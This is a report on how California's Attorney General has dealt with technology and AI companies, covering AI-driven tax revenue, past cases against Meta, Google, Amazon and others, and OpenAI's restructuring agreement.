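| Extra tax collections from the surge in AI share prices | About $11 billion | November 2025 |
| Increase in the three-year forecast for the largest taxes, almost all due to enthusiasm about AI | $25 billion | May 2026 |
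| Tax withheld on stock pay at ten large technology companies | About $14 billion a year | December 2026 |
| One-time tax withheld on stock pay at Anthropic's listing | About $1 billion | December 2026 |

The $14 billion is probably the most useful figure here because it is income tax withheld from the pay of technology company employees. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026) puts it at about 13% of all income tax withholding and nearly 40% of the growth in withholding so far in 2026. A year earlier, the office had estimated it at roughly $10 billion. But the state's largest technology companies include Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom as well as Google and Meta, so probably only part of the money comes from employees of frontier AI companies. The office also had to assume how many of each company's employees live in California.

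The $14 billion does not include Anthropic, which went public in November and raised more than $100 billion, a record (Ruwitch, 2026, *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO*). The state's $1 billion came from tax on employees' shares, not from the money Anthropic raised. California will collect more tax whenever Anthropic's staff receive more shares, so the state has a continuing interest in Anthropic's share price.

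Stock market listings bring California less tax than their size suggests. Facebook's 2012 listing yielded about $1.3 billion, according to The Next Web, which also reports that the AI listings may disappoint because some of the tax has already been paid. Many employees of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had been paying tax on their shares for years before any listing, and OpenAI let its staff sell $6.6 billion of shares privately. The $1 billion from Anthropic is less than 1% of the $146.7 billion in income tax that the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) forecast for the whole fiscal year.

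The governor's forecasters, at the Department of Finance, have been more optimistic than the Legislature's. In January 2026 they projected a deficit of about $3 billion, while the Legislative Analyst's Office had recently projected $18 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office attributed the gap mainly to the department leaving out the strong risk of a stock market fall. A governor who has already promised to spend the revenue from a boom has more reason to worry about anything that might end it. The department's next forecast will come with Becerra's budget in January.

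### What a crash would do

*The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published by the Legislative Analyst's Office in November, described the boom as an apparent speculative bubble. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had risen more than 150% since late 2022, and the state's income tax collections had grown at twice their historical rate for three years.

Even so, the state is heading for a $2 billion deficit by the end of the 2027–28 fiscal year, which could reach $15 billion a year later (Yu, 2026, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). Legislative analyst Gabriel Petek said that to close a gap that size, the state would have to cancel essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20 or find a very large new tax.

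If the market crashed during 2027, the annual deficit could reach $35 billion, and the state's reserves would not cover it. The Legislative Analyst's Office found that past major crashes cut income tax revenue by 30% for three years. A 30% fall from the 2026–27 forecast would cost the state about $44 billion a year.

These figures help explain why officials in Sacramento care so much about technology shares, but they are little help in predicting the effect of one lawsuit. The analysts think the boom may well end regardless of what the Attorney General does. A lawsuit against one company would directly affect only that company's shares, unless investors took it as a sign that governments were about to restrict the whole industry.

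### A tax bill and a penalty

Suppose employees of the engineer's company receive $10 billion of shares in a year. If California taxed the full amount at its top rate of 13.3%, the state would collect $1.33 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would have to prove 1,330 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to bring in as much.

The $10 billion figure is realistic. California employers normally withhold 10.23% of stock pay for state income tax, so the $1 billion from Anthropic's listing implies that its staff received about $10 billion of shares. The $1.33 billion estimate is a maximum, because some employees earn less than $1 million and some live in other states.

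SB 53's penalties are tiny beside the state's financial interest in a successful AI company. But a lawsuit would cost the state only the tax on any resulting fall in the share price, not the full $1.33 billion. If the price fell by 5% for a whole year, the state would lose at most $66.5 million, and if it recovered after a month, about $5.5 million. Either loss would still exceed the penalty for one or two violations of SB 53, so someone thinking only about the state's income might prefer not to sue.

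Other laws allow larger penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum would be $2.5 billion if a court found that the company had deceived a million customers and counted each as a violation, although a judge would be very unlikely to impose that much. Since those penalties fund consumer protection work and the tax does not, the deputies who would handle the engineer's case have more to gain from a penalty than from a high share price.

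The calculation also leaves out the harm that a case might prevent. Executives who secretly used a powerful model to control a company could do damage that no amount of tax revenue would make up for. Even in financial terms, the share price might fall much further if the secret came out two years later, after the executives had done something worse.

The early stages of an investigation put very little tax revenue at risk. An investigative subpoena that stays confidential cannot affect the share price, though a listed company might have to tell its investors about a serious investigation. Concern about revenue should therefore matter most when Bonta decides whether to announce an investigation or file a lawsuit. It gives him little reason to stop the engineer from taking a first look at the access logs.

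### OpenAI's talk of leaving

A company can also threaten to take its jobs and taxes elsewhere. In September 2025, while Bonta was still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's executives had discussed leaving California. According to SFist (2025), the newspaper relied on unnamed sources close to the company and described the move as a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI had $19 billion of funding at stake if regulators blocked the restructuring (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*).

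OpenAI responded that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's report and OpenAI's response can both be true, since executives can discuss leaving as a last resort without planning to do it. No public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI made the threat to Bonta directly, but he almost certainly saw the report, and a company can use an unattributed story to make a threat without having to defend it.

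If a company moved its headquarters out of California, the state would lose less tax revenue than headlines suggest. California taxes wages and stock pay for work done in the state, wherever the employer is based. It taxes a company's profits according to how much the company sells to Californian customers, so moving the head office would barely change that tax. To cut the state's revenue substantially, OpenAI would have had to move its researchers and engineers, many of whom could have stayed and joined a rival in the same city.

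Bonta could still have acted against OpenAI if it had left California. His authority over charities extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and a company that sells to Californians has to obey the state's consumer laws. But an Attorney General who drove away the state's most famous AI company would face terrible publicity, even if most of its employees stayed.

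### The promise to stay

When Bonta announced in October 2025 that he would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, he listed the company's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won, along with others on safety and charitable assets. He evidently expected voters to like this commitment. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) describes "a heavy lobbying campaign" before the approval.

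OpenAI's commitment to stay in California is weaker than it sounded. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the business in the state, subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission. A board that decided the mission required a move could argue that the agreement allowed one, and the agreement sets no penalty for leaving. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move either headquarters, which would give Bonta time to go to court or to the press.

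The introductory clauses also describe OpenAI as creating thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion of economic benefit for California each year, and as a future source of "material local and state tax revenue". Jobs and taxes have little to do with the legal question before Bonta, which was whether a charity's assets were serving their purpose.

A senior assistant attorney general signed a document that listed jobs and tax revenue as part of the background to the decision. This is the best direct evidence that California's income from AI has come up in the Attorney General's dealings with an AI company, but it doesn't show that jobs or tax revenue changed the decision. Company lawyers like to put flattering clauses into agreements, and the office may have accepted these because it gave up nothing by doing so.

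Bonta may also have wanted OpenAI to stay because a company is easier to supervise when its directors and records are in San Francisco. The agreement requires the same 21 days' notice for relocation as for a change in the business's mission or in who controls it, which suggests that the office also saw relocation as a problem for its oversight.

OpenAI's promise did not protect it from later cases. The agreement expressly preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, and Bonta exercised his a year later by suing the company. If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the agreement would not stop the Attorney General's office from investigating.

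### The dispute over taxing billionaires

Californians argued about the same threat on a larger scale in 2026. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires to make up for federal health care funding cuts. By June the union had enough signatures to qualify the proposal for the November ballot and was asking Newsom to support a 2% tax instead, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. Newsom remained opposed, arguing that a tax in only one state would drive entrepreneurs out and weaken the economy.

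The proposal would have taxed people who lived in California on January 1, 2026. Several technology billionaires reportedly moved their homes or investment companies out of the state before that date, so Newsom's fear had some basis. But their employees mostly stayed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California, and the tax withheld on technology workers' stock pay rose during the year.

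California also loses less income tax than one might expect when a billionaire leaves, because many billionaires rarely sell their shares. In 2023–25, California's billionaires paid roughly $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or about 2.4% of the total. The larger risk, which nobody can measure yet, is that a founder who leaves will start the next company somewhere else.

California voters raised the top income tax rates by up to three percentage points in 2012. Fewer than 1% of the taxpayers who faced the highest new rate appear to have left the state the following year because of the increase, although some who stayed reported less income. A lawsuit against an AI company would give its employees much less reason to leave than a tax on their own wealth or income.

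Bonta's office had only a formal role in the billionaire tax, because the Attorney General writes the official title and summary of every proposed ballot measure. But Newsom took billionaires seriously when they argued that the tax would drive them away, which suggests he might have done the same if an AI company had warned that a lawsuit would drive it away.

### How the budget could influence Bonta

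Suppose Bonta's deputies are ready to sue the engineer's company in early 2028, when the state is trying to close a $15 billion deficit. Becerra would have the most to lose. He could ask Bonta to delay the case rather than drop it, and a request to wait until the budget had passed or the company had gone public would sound responsible.

Legislators would have a similar interest, because they approve the Attorney General's funding and would have to vote for cuts if revenue fell. State Senator Jacqui Irwin told Capitol Weekly that the budget was "at the mercy of the stock market". But the Legislature passed SB 1047 and SB 53 during the boom, while companies were warning that regulation would damage the industry. Most legislators evidently did not think the state's income depended on leaving AI companies alone.

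California's income from AI could also influence Bonta through public-sector unions. The General Fund pays many of their members, and the constitution reserves roughly 40% of it for schools and community colleges. Unions are also Bonta's biggest donors, so he would listen if they feared for their members' jobs. So far, though, unions seem more interested in taxing AI wealth than in protecting the companies that create it. SFist noted that a coalition of labour and nonprofit groups opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and the health care workers' union pressed for its tax despite Newsom's warning.

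Voters would notice cuts to schools or health care, but few would blame the Attorney General for a fall in share prices unless the company spent heavily to persuade them. Voters also seem less worried than Newsom about driving rich people away. In November 2026 they approved Proposition 3, which made the state's higher income tax rates on top earners permanent.

Bonta may have his own reasons to care about the state's finances, even if nobody lobbies him. If he hopes to run for governor in 2030, he would not want a rival to accuse him of helping to cause a crash. His department also depends partly on the General Fund, so a deep deficit could force it to cut staff. These motives are plausible, but they are inferences from his position. No public document or witness has shown that Bonta or his deputies dropped, delayed or weakened an AI case to protect tax revenue.

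### Why the boom might encourage a lawsuit

Bonta's strongest reasons to act are that his office represents consumers, most of whom own few or no AI shares, and that an AI company rich enough to support the state budget is also rich enough to pay a large settlement. These reasons have little to do with tax. Settlement money would be more welcome in a bad budget year, but the $410 million that Harris won from the banks in 2012 would cover little more than 1% of a $35 billion deficit.

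He also sued OpenAI when the state had a lot to lose. He filed the case on November 15, 2026, three days before the Legislative Analyst's Office warned of a crash and four days before Anthropic's shares began trading. If fear of losing state revenue strongly restrained him, it should have done so then. The lawsuit did not prevent Anthropic's record listing, which suggests that a case against one leading AI company does not necessarily scare investors away from the others.

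But OpenAI's security failures were already public, unlike the engineer's allegation. The Attorney General would be most tempted to put off a case the public didn't know about just before a large stock market listing, when announcing it could delay a big tax payment and the company's lawyers would be pressing hardest for silence.

A crash in the value of AI companies would remove much of the temptation to go easy on them, because the state would have less revenue to protect. Investors who had lost money would want someone to blame, and employees whose shares had become worthless might be more willing to talk. Bonta could then find it easier to sue AI executives than during the boom, but he might have fewer staff to do it.

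## How did the office treat technology companies before AI?

California depended on technology companies for jobs and taxes long before the AI boom, so the office's record with them is a fair guide to how it treats defendants that matter to the state. Kamala Harris mostly negotiated with the largest companies. Xavier Becerra investigated Facebook in secret and was slow to join other states against Google. Rob Bonta has sued several of the largest companies.

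The table counts time from the event that started each case to the office's first public action.

| Case | What started it | Evidence from insiders | Time to public action | Partners | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App stores (Harris) | Apps without privacy policies | None known | Unclear | None | Voluntary agreement, 2012 |
| Delta's app (Harris) | A missing privacy policy | None known | Under two months from a warning letter | None | Lost in 2013 and on appeal |
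| Facebook privacy (Becerra) | Press reports, March 2018 | Yes, through the press | 20 months | None | No known lawsuit or settlement |
| Google search (Becerra) | Other states' inquiry, September 2019 | None known | 15 months | US Justice Department and other states | Judge ruled against Google in 2024 |
| Uber and Lyft (Becerra) | New employment law, January 2020 | None known | 4 months | Three cities | Injunction, then voters exempted the companies |
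| Amazon's prices (Bonta) | Concerns about its treatment of sellers | None known | About 2 years | None | No trial yet |
| Meta and teenagers (Bonta) | Leaked research, September 2021 | Yes, extensive | 2 months to an inquiry, 25 to a lawsuit | 50 other attorneys general by the end | Settlement of up to $17 billion |
| TikTok and teenagers (Bonta) | Concern about social media and children | None known | 31 months from inquiry to lawsuit | 13 other attorneys general | Apparently still pending |

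### Harris and the app stores

A 2003 California law requires commercial websites and online services that collect personal information to post a privacy policy. Many makers of phone apps ignored it, and Harris could not easily sue thousands of them. In February 2012 she reached an agreement with six companies that ran app stores: Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry. They agreed to let users read an app's privacy policy before downloading the app and to give them a way to report apps that broke the rules. Facebook joined in June.

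The agreement contained no penalties for the app stores and no accusations against them. In effect, Harris recruited the largest companies to help her enforce the law against smaller ones. She had won her first election as Attorney General by less than a percentage point, and a fight with Apple and Google, which were very popular at the time, would have been risky.

Harris then set up a privacy unit, which sent warning letters to the makers of dozens of apps. In December 2012 it sued Delta Air Lines, whose app had no privacy policy, a violation anyone with a phone could check. A judge dismissed the case five months later because federal law stops states from regulating airlines' services, and an appeals court agreed in 2016.

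Critics later said Harris had been soft on the largest technology companies. Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp while she was Attorney General, and she challenged neither deal. She also raised money from technology executives. When she did take action, the settlements were small. In 2013 California and dozens of other states settled with Google for $17 million, less than three hours of the company's revenue, over its tracking of users of Apple's Safari browser. The following year eBay paid California $3.75 million to settle claims that it and another company had agreed not to hire each other's staff.

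In the office's defence, federal regulators normally review mergers and had let both Facebook deals through, and no state brought a major antitrust case against Google or Facebook until 2020. The agreement with the app stores also probably did more for privacy than the Delta lawsuit. This defence is reasonable on mergers, but it doesn't explain why the penalties were so small.

Harris's most aggressive case was against Backpage, a classified advertising site notorious for sex trafficking. It was a much less popular company, with obvious victims and few allies in Californian politics. In October 2016, a month before voters elected her to the Senate, Harris's office charged Backpage's chief executive with pimping. A judge dismissed those charges in December, but the chief executive pleaded guilty to other offences in 2018.

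### Becerra's secret inquiry into Facebook

In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The newspapers' main source, Christopher Wylie, had worked for the consultancy rather than for Facebook. Becerra's office sent Facebook a subpoena that June and did not announce it.

The public found out about the investigation in November 2019, when the office asked a San Francisco court to make Facebook hand over documents. According to the state's court papers, Facebook had taken about a year to answer the first subpoena, then left 19 written questions from a second round unanswered and refused to search the emails of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Facebook said it had cooperated extensively and provided hundreds of thousands of documents. Becerra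 said he would not have announced the investigation if the company had complied.

The office had been investigating one of the world's most famous companies for 17 months without telling the public. Becerra won an election in November 2018 without using the investigation to attract votes, which is hard to explain if attorneys general care only about publicity. So an insider who hears nothing after sending a warning can't conclude that the office has ignored it.

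But the secret investigation does not appear to have led to a California lawsuit or settlement over Cambridge Analytica. By the time Becerra went to court, the Federal Trade Commission had already fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office thought the federal fine was enough, found too little evidence, or lost interest when Becerra left.

### Google, Uber and Lyft

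In September 2019, 50 attorneys general announced an antitrust investigation of Google. California and Alabama were the only states that did not join. Becerra's office would not say why, citing the need to protect any investigations of its own. By July 2020 the press was reporting that California had opened a separate investigation, which made it less likely that Becerra had stayed out to protect a home-state company.

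Technology companies had also cultivated attorneys general in other states. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, obtained communications showing that Facebook had enlisted Vermont's attorney general when it wanted changes to a privacy bill, and Georgia's when it was pitching for a data centre. These relationships did not give Facebook lasting protection, at least in Vermont, which later helped lead an investigation of Instagram.

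The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 alongside 11 states, all with Republican attorneys general. In December, Becerra became the first Democratic attorney general to join the suit, four days after President-elect Joe Biden chose him as health secretary. By then he risked little, because he was about to leave office and the Justice Department was running the case. California shared in the victory when a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

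California was less successful in a second antitrust case, filed in December 2020, in which 46 states accused Facebook of buying up its rivals. A judge dismissed it in 2021, mainly because the states had waited too long to challenge the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, neither of which Harris had contested. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

Becerra moved much faster against Uber and Lyft. A state law that took effect in January 2020 made it harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, but both companies kept treating their drivers that way. In May, Becerra and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued them. The companies openly said that their drivers were contractors, so the office did not need an insider. The politics also favoured a lawsuit, since unions had campaigned hard for the law.

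In August a judge ordered the companies to treat drivers as employees. They threatened to stop operating in California, and an appeals court let them continue as before while it considered the case. They and other ride and delivery companies then spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure exempting them from the law. About 59% of voters approved it that November. The state could still pursue pay that drivers had lost earlier, but it could no longer use the law to make the companies treat drivers as employees.

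AI companies could easily afford a campaign of that size. But voters would be harder to persuade if the purpose was to let executives use a secret model without supervision, because voters would not be at risk of losing a service they use.

### Bonta's cases against Amazon and TikTok

Bonta sued Amazon in September 2022, eight weeks before the election that gave him his first full term. The office alleged that Amazon kept prices high everywhere by penalising sellers who offered lower prices on other sites. The office's lawyers had investigated for about two years, starting under Becerra, and had interviewed sellers and Amazon's competitors.

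The case against Amazon has gone slowly and unevenly. The office's list of achievements, *Attorney General Bonta's Recent Work to Make Life More Affordable for Californians*, includes two victories in the case, one in April 2026 and another that gave the public access to evidence. The office also asked for an order to stop Amazon from pressing rivals to raise prices, and the judge heard that request in August. Godoy (2026), in *Judge likely to deny California's bid to stop Amazon's alleged price fixing*, called the judge's first reaction a setback for Bonta. The judge then refused the order, and Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* reported that he criticised the state for making a "last-minute request" about conduct it had not shown to be continuing.

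The trial was due to begin in January 2027, but the judge has called that date unrealistic, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. California will therefore probably wait well over four years for a trial.

Bonta's defeat in August came ten weeks before he faced voters and did him no visible harm, but few voters notice a preliminary ruling in an antitrust case, and his race was safe. On August 31 he sued Amazon again, this time accusing it of overcharging businesses that advertise on its site (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales*, 2026). His partners were a bipartisan group of attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, part of the Trump administration, which he was regularly suing.

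The TikTok case began as a companion to the one against Meta. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that attorneys general began investigating in 2022 how TikTok affects young people. Bonta sued in October 2024, when 13 other attorneys general filed similar cases in their own courts. He alleges that TikTok kept features it knew were harmful to young users. The case was still ongoing in November 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and no judgment or settlement appears to have followed.

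### Frances Haugen's documents

The Meta case is the closest precedent for an insider allegation against an AI company. The concern behind it dates to at least May 2021, when 44 attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for children under 13. According to NAAG, the company ignored the request.

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook that month with thousands of pages of copied internal documents. In September, The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them. One slide from 2020 read "We make body issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls", according to Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation. According to another slide, 13% of girls linked Instagram to an increase in thoughts of suicide and self-harm. Facebook replied that the first figure covered only girls who had already reported problems, and that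 people were taking the documents out of context.

The research relied on surveys and focus groups, so it was weak evidence that Instagram had caused the harm. It was much better evidence that the company knew about a possible danger while reassuring the public, and such evidence is very useful in a deception case.

Haugen's lawyers then gave documents to the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Vermont, Nebraska and Tennessee, as GigaLaw's *Lawyers for Facebook Whistleblower Share Documents with State Officials* (2021) reported in mid-October. All five had just led a joint letter to the Senate about Instagram and children, so the lawyers seem to have picked offices that already wanted the evidence.

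On November 18, Bonta announced a nationwide investigation into Instagram's impact on young people (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram's Impact on Young People*, 2021). The eight states leading it included all five that had received documents. His announcement cited press reports about the company's own research and did not mention Haugen.

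The office therefore acted within about two months of the first newspaper story. That is encouraging for insiders, but Haugen had advantages that the engineer in the invented case lacks. Her documents were already on front pages, so Bonta risked little by acting and would have faced awkward questions if he had not. The documents were also about children, a subject on which a bipartisan group of attorneys general had already taken a position. The engineer would be asking the office to believe something that nobody else had reported.

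Announcing an investigation also took little effort. Other offices did even less with Haugen's material. Connecticut's attorney general led a coalition of 14 attorneys general in a letter demanding answers about a secret list of prominent users whom Facebook exempted from its rules, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Seeks Answers on Facebook XCheck Protections for "Disinformation Dozen"* (2021). A letter like that takes an afternoon's work and lets an attorney general be seen challenging a company over a scandal.

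### From the inquiry to the trial

Twenty-three months later, on October 24, 2023, Bonta and 32 other attorneys general sued Meta in federal court, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and eight more announced cases of their own. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively, lied about the dangers, and illegally collected data from children under 13. California's claims rested partly on the Unfair Competition Law.

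By then the states had much more evidence than Haugen's papers. At the announcement, Bonta said Meta had internally discussed the harm done by the "like" button and decided to keep it, LAist reported. Much of the evidence was redacted in the first public version of the complaint. When a fuller version came out in November, Bonta told reporters the case was now "there in black and white", according to CBS News.

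Meta fought the case for almost three years. *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says that the company failed to get the case dismissed in 2024, failed again to avoid a trial in June 2026, and lost a last appeal a week before the trial began. New Jersey's attorney general said her state alone had spent thousands of hours on the investigation. A single office would have struggled to sustain that workload alongside its other cases.

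The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey presenting the case.

### What the insiders added

The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, who had worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant from 2019 to 2021. NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) called him a linchpin of the case. He testified that he had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times and that Zuckerberg's public denial of putting profit before safety was inaccurate. Under cross-examination, he agreed that his well-qualified teams had not solved any of the safety problems either.

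Meta tried to stop Béjar from testifying because he had sent relevant messages on Signal that deleted themselves (Swift, 2026, *Meta moves to block 'star' witness Bejar testimony*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him testify anyway (Swift, 2026, *Bejar can testify in Meta trial, US judge says*). Any insider who talks to friends or reporters through disappearing messages could face the same objection, and a stricter judge might uphold it.

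The testimony of a second former employee, Jason Sattizahn, caused more difficulty. He was a researcher at Meta until 2024 and had told a New Mexico jury that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research". Meta argued that what its lawyers had told him was confidential legal advice. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers would let him describe particular occasions when a lawyer interfered with research, but not make general claims about the company. She noted that he was "not a high-level employee". She also found that a Meta lawyer had wrongly claimed confidentiality in one instance she reviewed.

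This would matter to the engineer, who knows what the access logs record but has only an outsider's view of the executives' intentions. A judge might well admit the engineer's testimony about the logs but exclude opinions about what the executives intended. If the executives had included a company lawyer in their discussions, the state might also have to fight for months over which parts of those discussions it could see.

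Haugen's leak also changed how Meta's staff wrote. Evidence in the trial showed that lawyers had replaced "worried" with "caring deeply". MLex (2026) reported that a Meta witness saw no real difference between the two phrases. The evidence also showed that a member of the Instagram well-being team wrote in a chat about avoiding more "facebook files", the name of the Journal's series. AI companies have had five years to learn from Meta's experience, so the next insider may find fewer candid documents to copy.

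Whistleblowers and other former staff were clearly crucial to the states' cases against Meta, as Hughes (2026) concluded in *Former Meta employees who shared documents crucial to US AGs' cases*. The states also needed investigators who could demand the rest of the company's files, and Haugen's documents gave them a good idea of what to ask for.

### The settlement with Meta

Meta settled on August 26, eight days after the trial opened and before Zuckerberg testified. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion.

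Under the agreement, users under 18 may spend at most two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and may not use them between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must also hide "like" counts from these users and check users' ages more carefully. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that an independent auditor will have access to the company's data, systems and staff, and that most of the obligations last for ten years. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

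The auditor is probably the most interesting part for AI. The states sued under a general consumer protection law and obtained continuing access inside a company, which SB 53 does not give them. A similar settlement with the engineer's company could have an independent inspector check the access logs.

Meta's settlement with the states is worth less than the $17 billion headline figure suggests. Maxwell (2026), in *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit*, reported that about $12 billion is certain, spread over ten years, and that the states had been seeking roughly $200 billion. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so each year's payment would be a little over two days of revenue. Meta will pay the other $5 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026) in *Meta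 reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states therefore have a new financial reason to press TikTok.

California expects between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion from its settlement with Meta, or at most just over $50 per resident, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. New Mexico, which sued Meta alone and took its case through trial, won a penalty of $942 million, or about $440 per resident. An appeal could still reduce that award, but the comparison suggests that a large coalition may settle for less than a determined state could win alone.

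The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that more was needed to deal with Meta's abusive use of data. The settlement also ended the public trial early. If the trial had continued, a verdict might have established whether Meta broke the law, and Zuckerberg would probably have had to answer questions under oath.

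The settlement was an excellent result for Bonta because he could announce billions of dollars and new protections for children ten weeks before an election, without waiting for a jury. But by then, a child who was 13 when the Journal published Haugen's documents was about 18 and too old for the new limits.

### Which patterns hold?

In almost every case, the public already knew about the problem before the office took its first known step. No case in the table began with a private warning from a technology employee. But the table is biased because it can include only investigations that became public. If Facebook had answered Becerra's questions, his inquiry might be missing from the table too. The office may have received private warnings about other companies and either investigated them and found nothing or discarded them.

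The office often works with other states, particularly when the defendant is large and the harm is national. But it acted alone against Amazon in 2022 and over Cambridge Analytica, and acting alone can be lucrative. In 2022, 40 states settled with Google for $391.5 million over claims that it misled users about tracking their location. California stayed out and got $93 million a year later. If other states weren't interested in the engineer's warning, California would have the money and staff to pursue it alone.

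The office often takes a long time to sue, but not always. It sued Delta and Uber within months because the evidence was publicly visible and the only dispute was about the law. It took about two years or more to sue Amazon, Meta and TikTok, where the important facts were inside the companies. The engineer's evidence would shorten that kind of investigation, as Haugen's did, but the office would still have to show what the executives had used the model for.

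Most of the successful cases ended in settlements, but the office can also win at trial. Its own list of achievements includes an April 2026 verdict against the ticketing companies Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

Elections only partly explain when the office acted against technology companies. Bonta sued Amazon and settled with Meta shortly before facing voters, but he sued Meta in a year with no statewide election, and Becerra kept quiet about Facebook throughout his 2018 campaign. The office has also acted against companies based in California, including Google, Meta, Uber and Lyft.

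The office has become tougher on technology companies since Harris was Attorney General. Bonta may be bolder than she was, but that would not explain why Becerra became more willing to take on Google between 2019 and 2020. In those years, much of the public turned against the largest technology companies, and attorneys general in both parties began to sue them. Joining them was much less politically risky than suing would have been for Harris in 2012.

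## How has the office treated AI companies so far?

The office began scrutinizing AI companies much earlier in their rise than it did social media companies. Facebook was 14 years old when Becerra sent it a subpoena over Cambridge Analytica. Bonta began investigating OpenAI in 2024, less than two years after it released ChatGPT. He has since negotiated with the company, let it restructure and sued it, but has taken no known action on at least two public complaints about it. He has also had two disputes with xAI.

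### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with the stated purpose of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which raised the money to build its models and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business and give the charity shares in exchange.

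A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, so Bonta had to decide how to treat the charity's control of OpenAI. If control was simply a valuable asset, the charity could sell it at a fair price and spend the proceeds on good works. But if control was the charity's means of keeping AI safe, perhaps no price was high enough, because a rich foundation with no say over the company cannot stop it from releasing a dangerous model.

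People who petitioned Bonta made both arguments. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and foundations, worried most about the money. It wanted an independent valuation and an independent charity to hold whatever the public was owed. In April 2025, more than 30 people, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and ten former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to keep the charity in control of OpenAI.

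Those former employees are the clearest example of AI insiders influencing the office, but they relied mostly on OpenAI's public promises and founding documents, so Bonta's lawyers did not have to decide whether to believe them about something secret. The lawyers would have to trust the engineer in the hypothetical case much more.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, partly because of its talks with the two attorneys general. Bonta and Jennings pressed the company further in September, writing that its safeguards had failed and citing the suicide of a Californian teenager who had talked to ChatGPT at length and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Later that month Bonta spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and came away "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*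 (2025).

Five weeks after that interview, Bonta announced that he would not oppose the restructuring. Besides its commitment to stay in California, OpenAI had agreed to several terms on safety and governance:

- the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them;
- the Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the business from releasing a model;
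- on safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' returns;
- OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about major changes to its mission or control.

Critics thought Bonta had conceded too much. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they would largely be supervising themselves. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, but gave up its claim on all profits above the investors' caps, which could have been worth far more if OpenAI became as successful as its founders hoped. The agreement also sets no penalties for breaking its terms.

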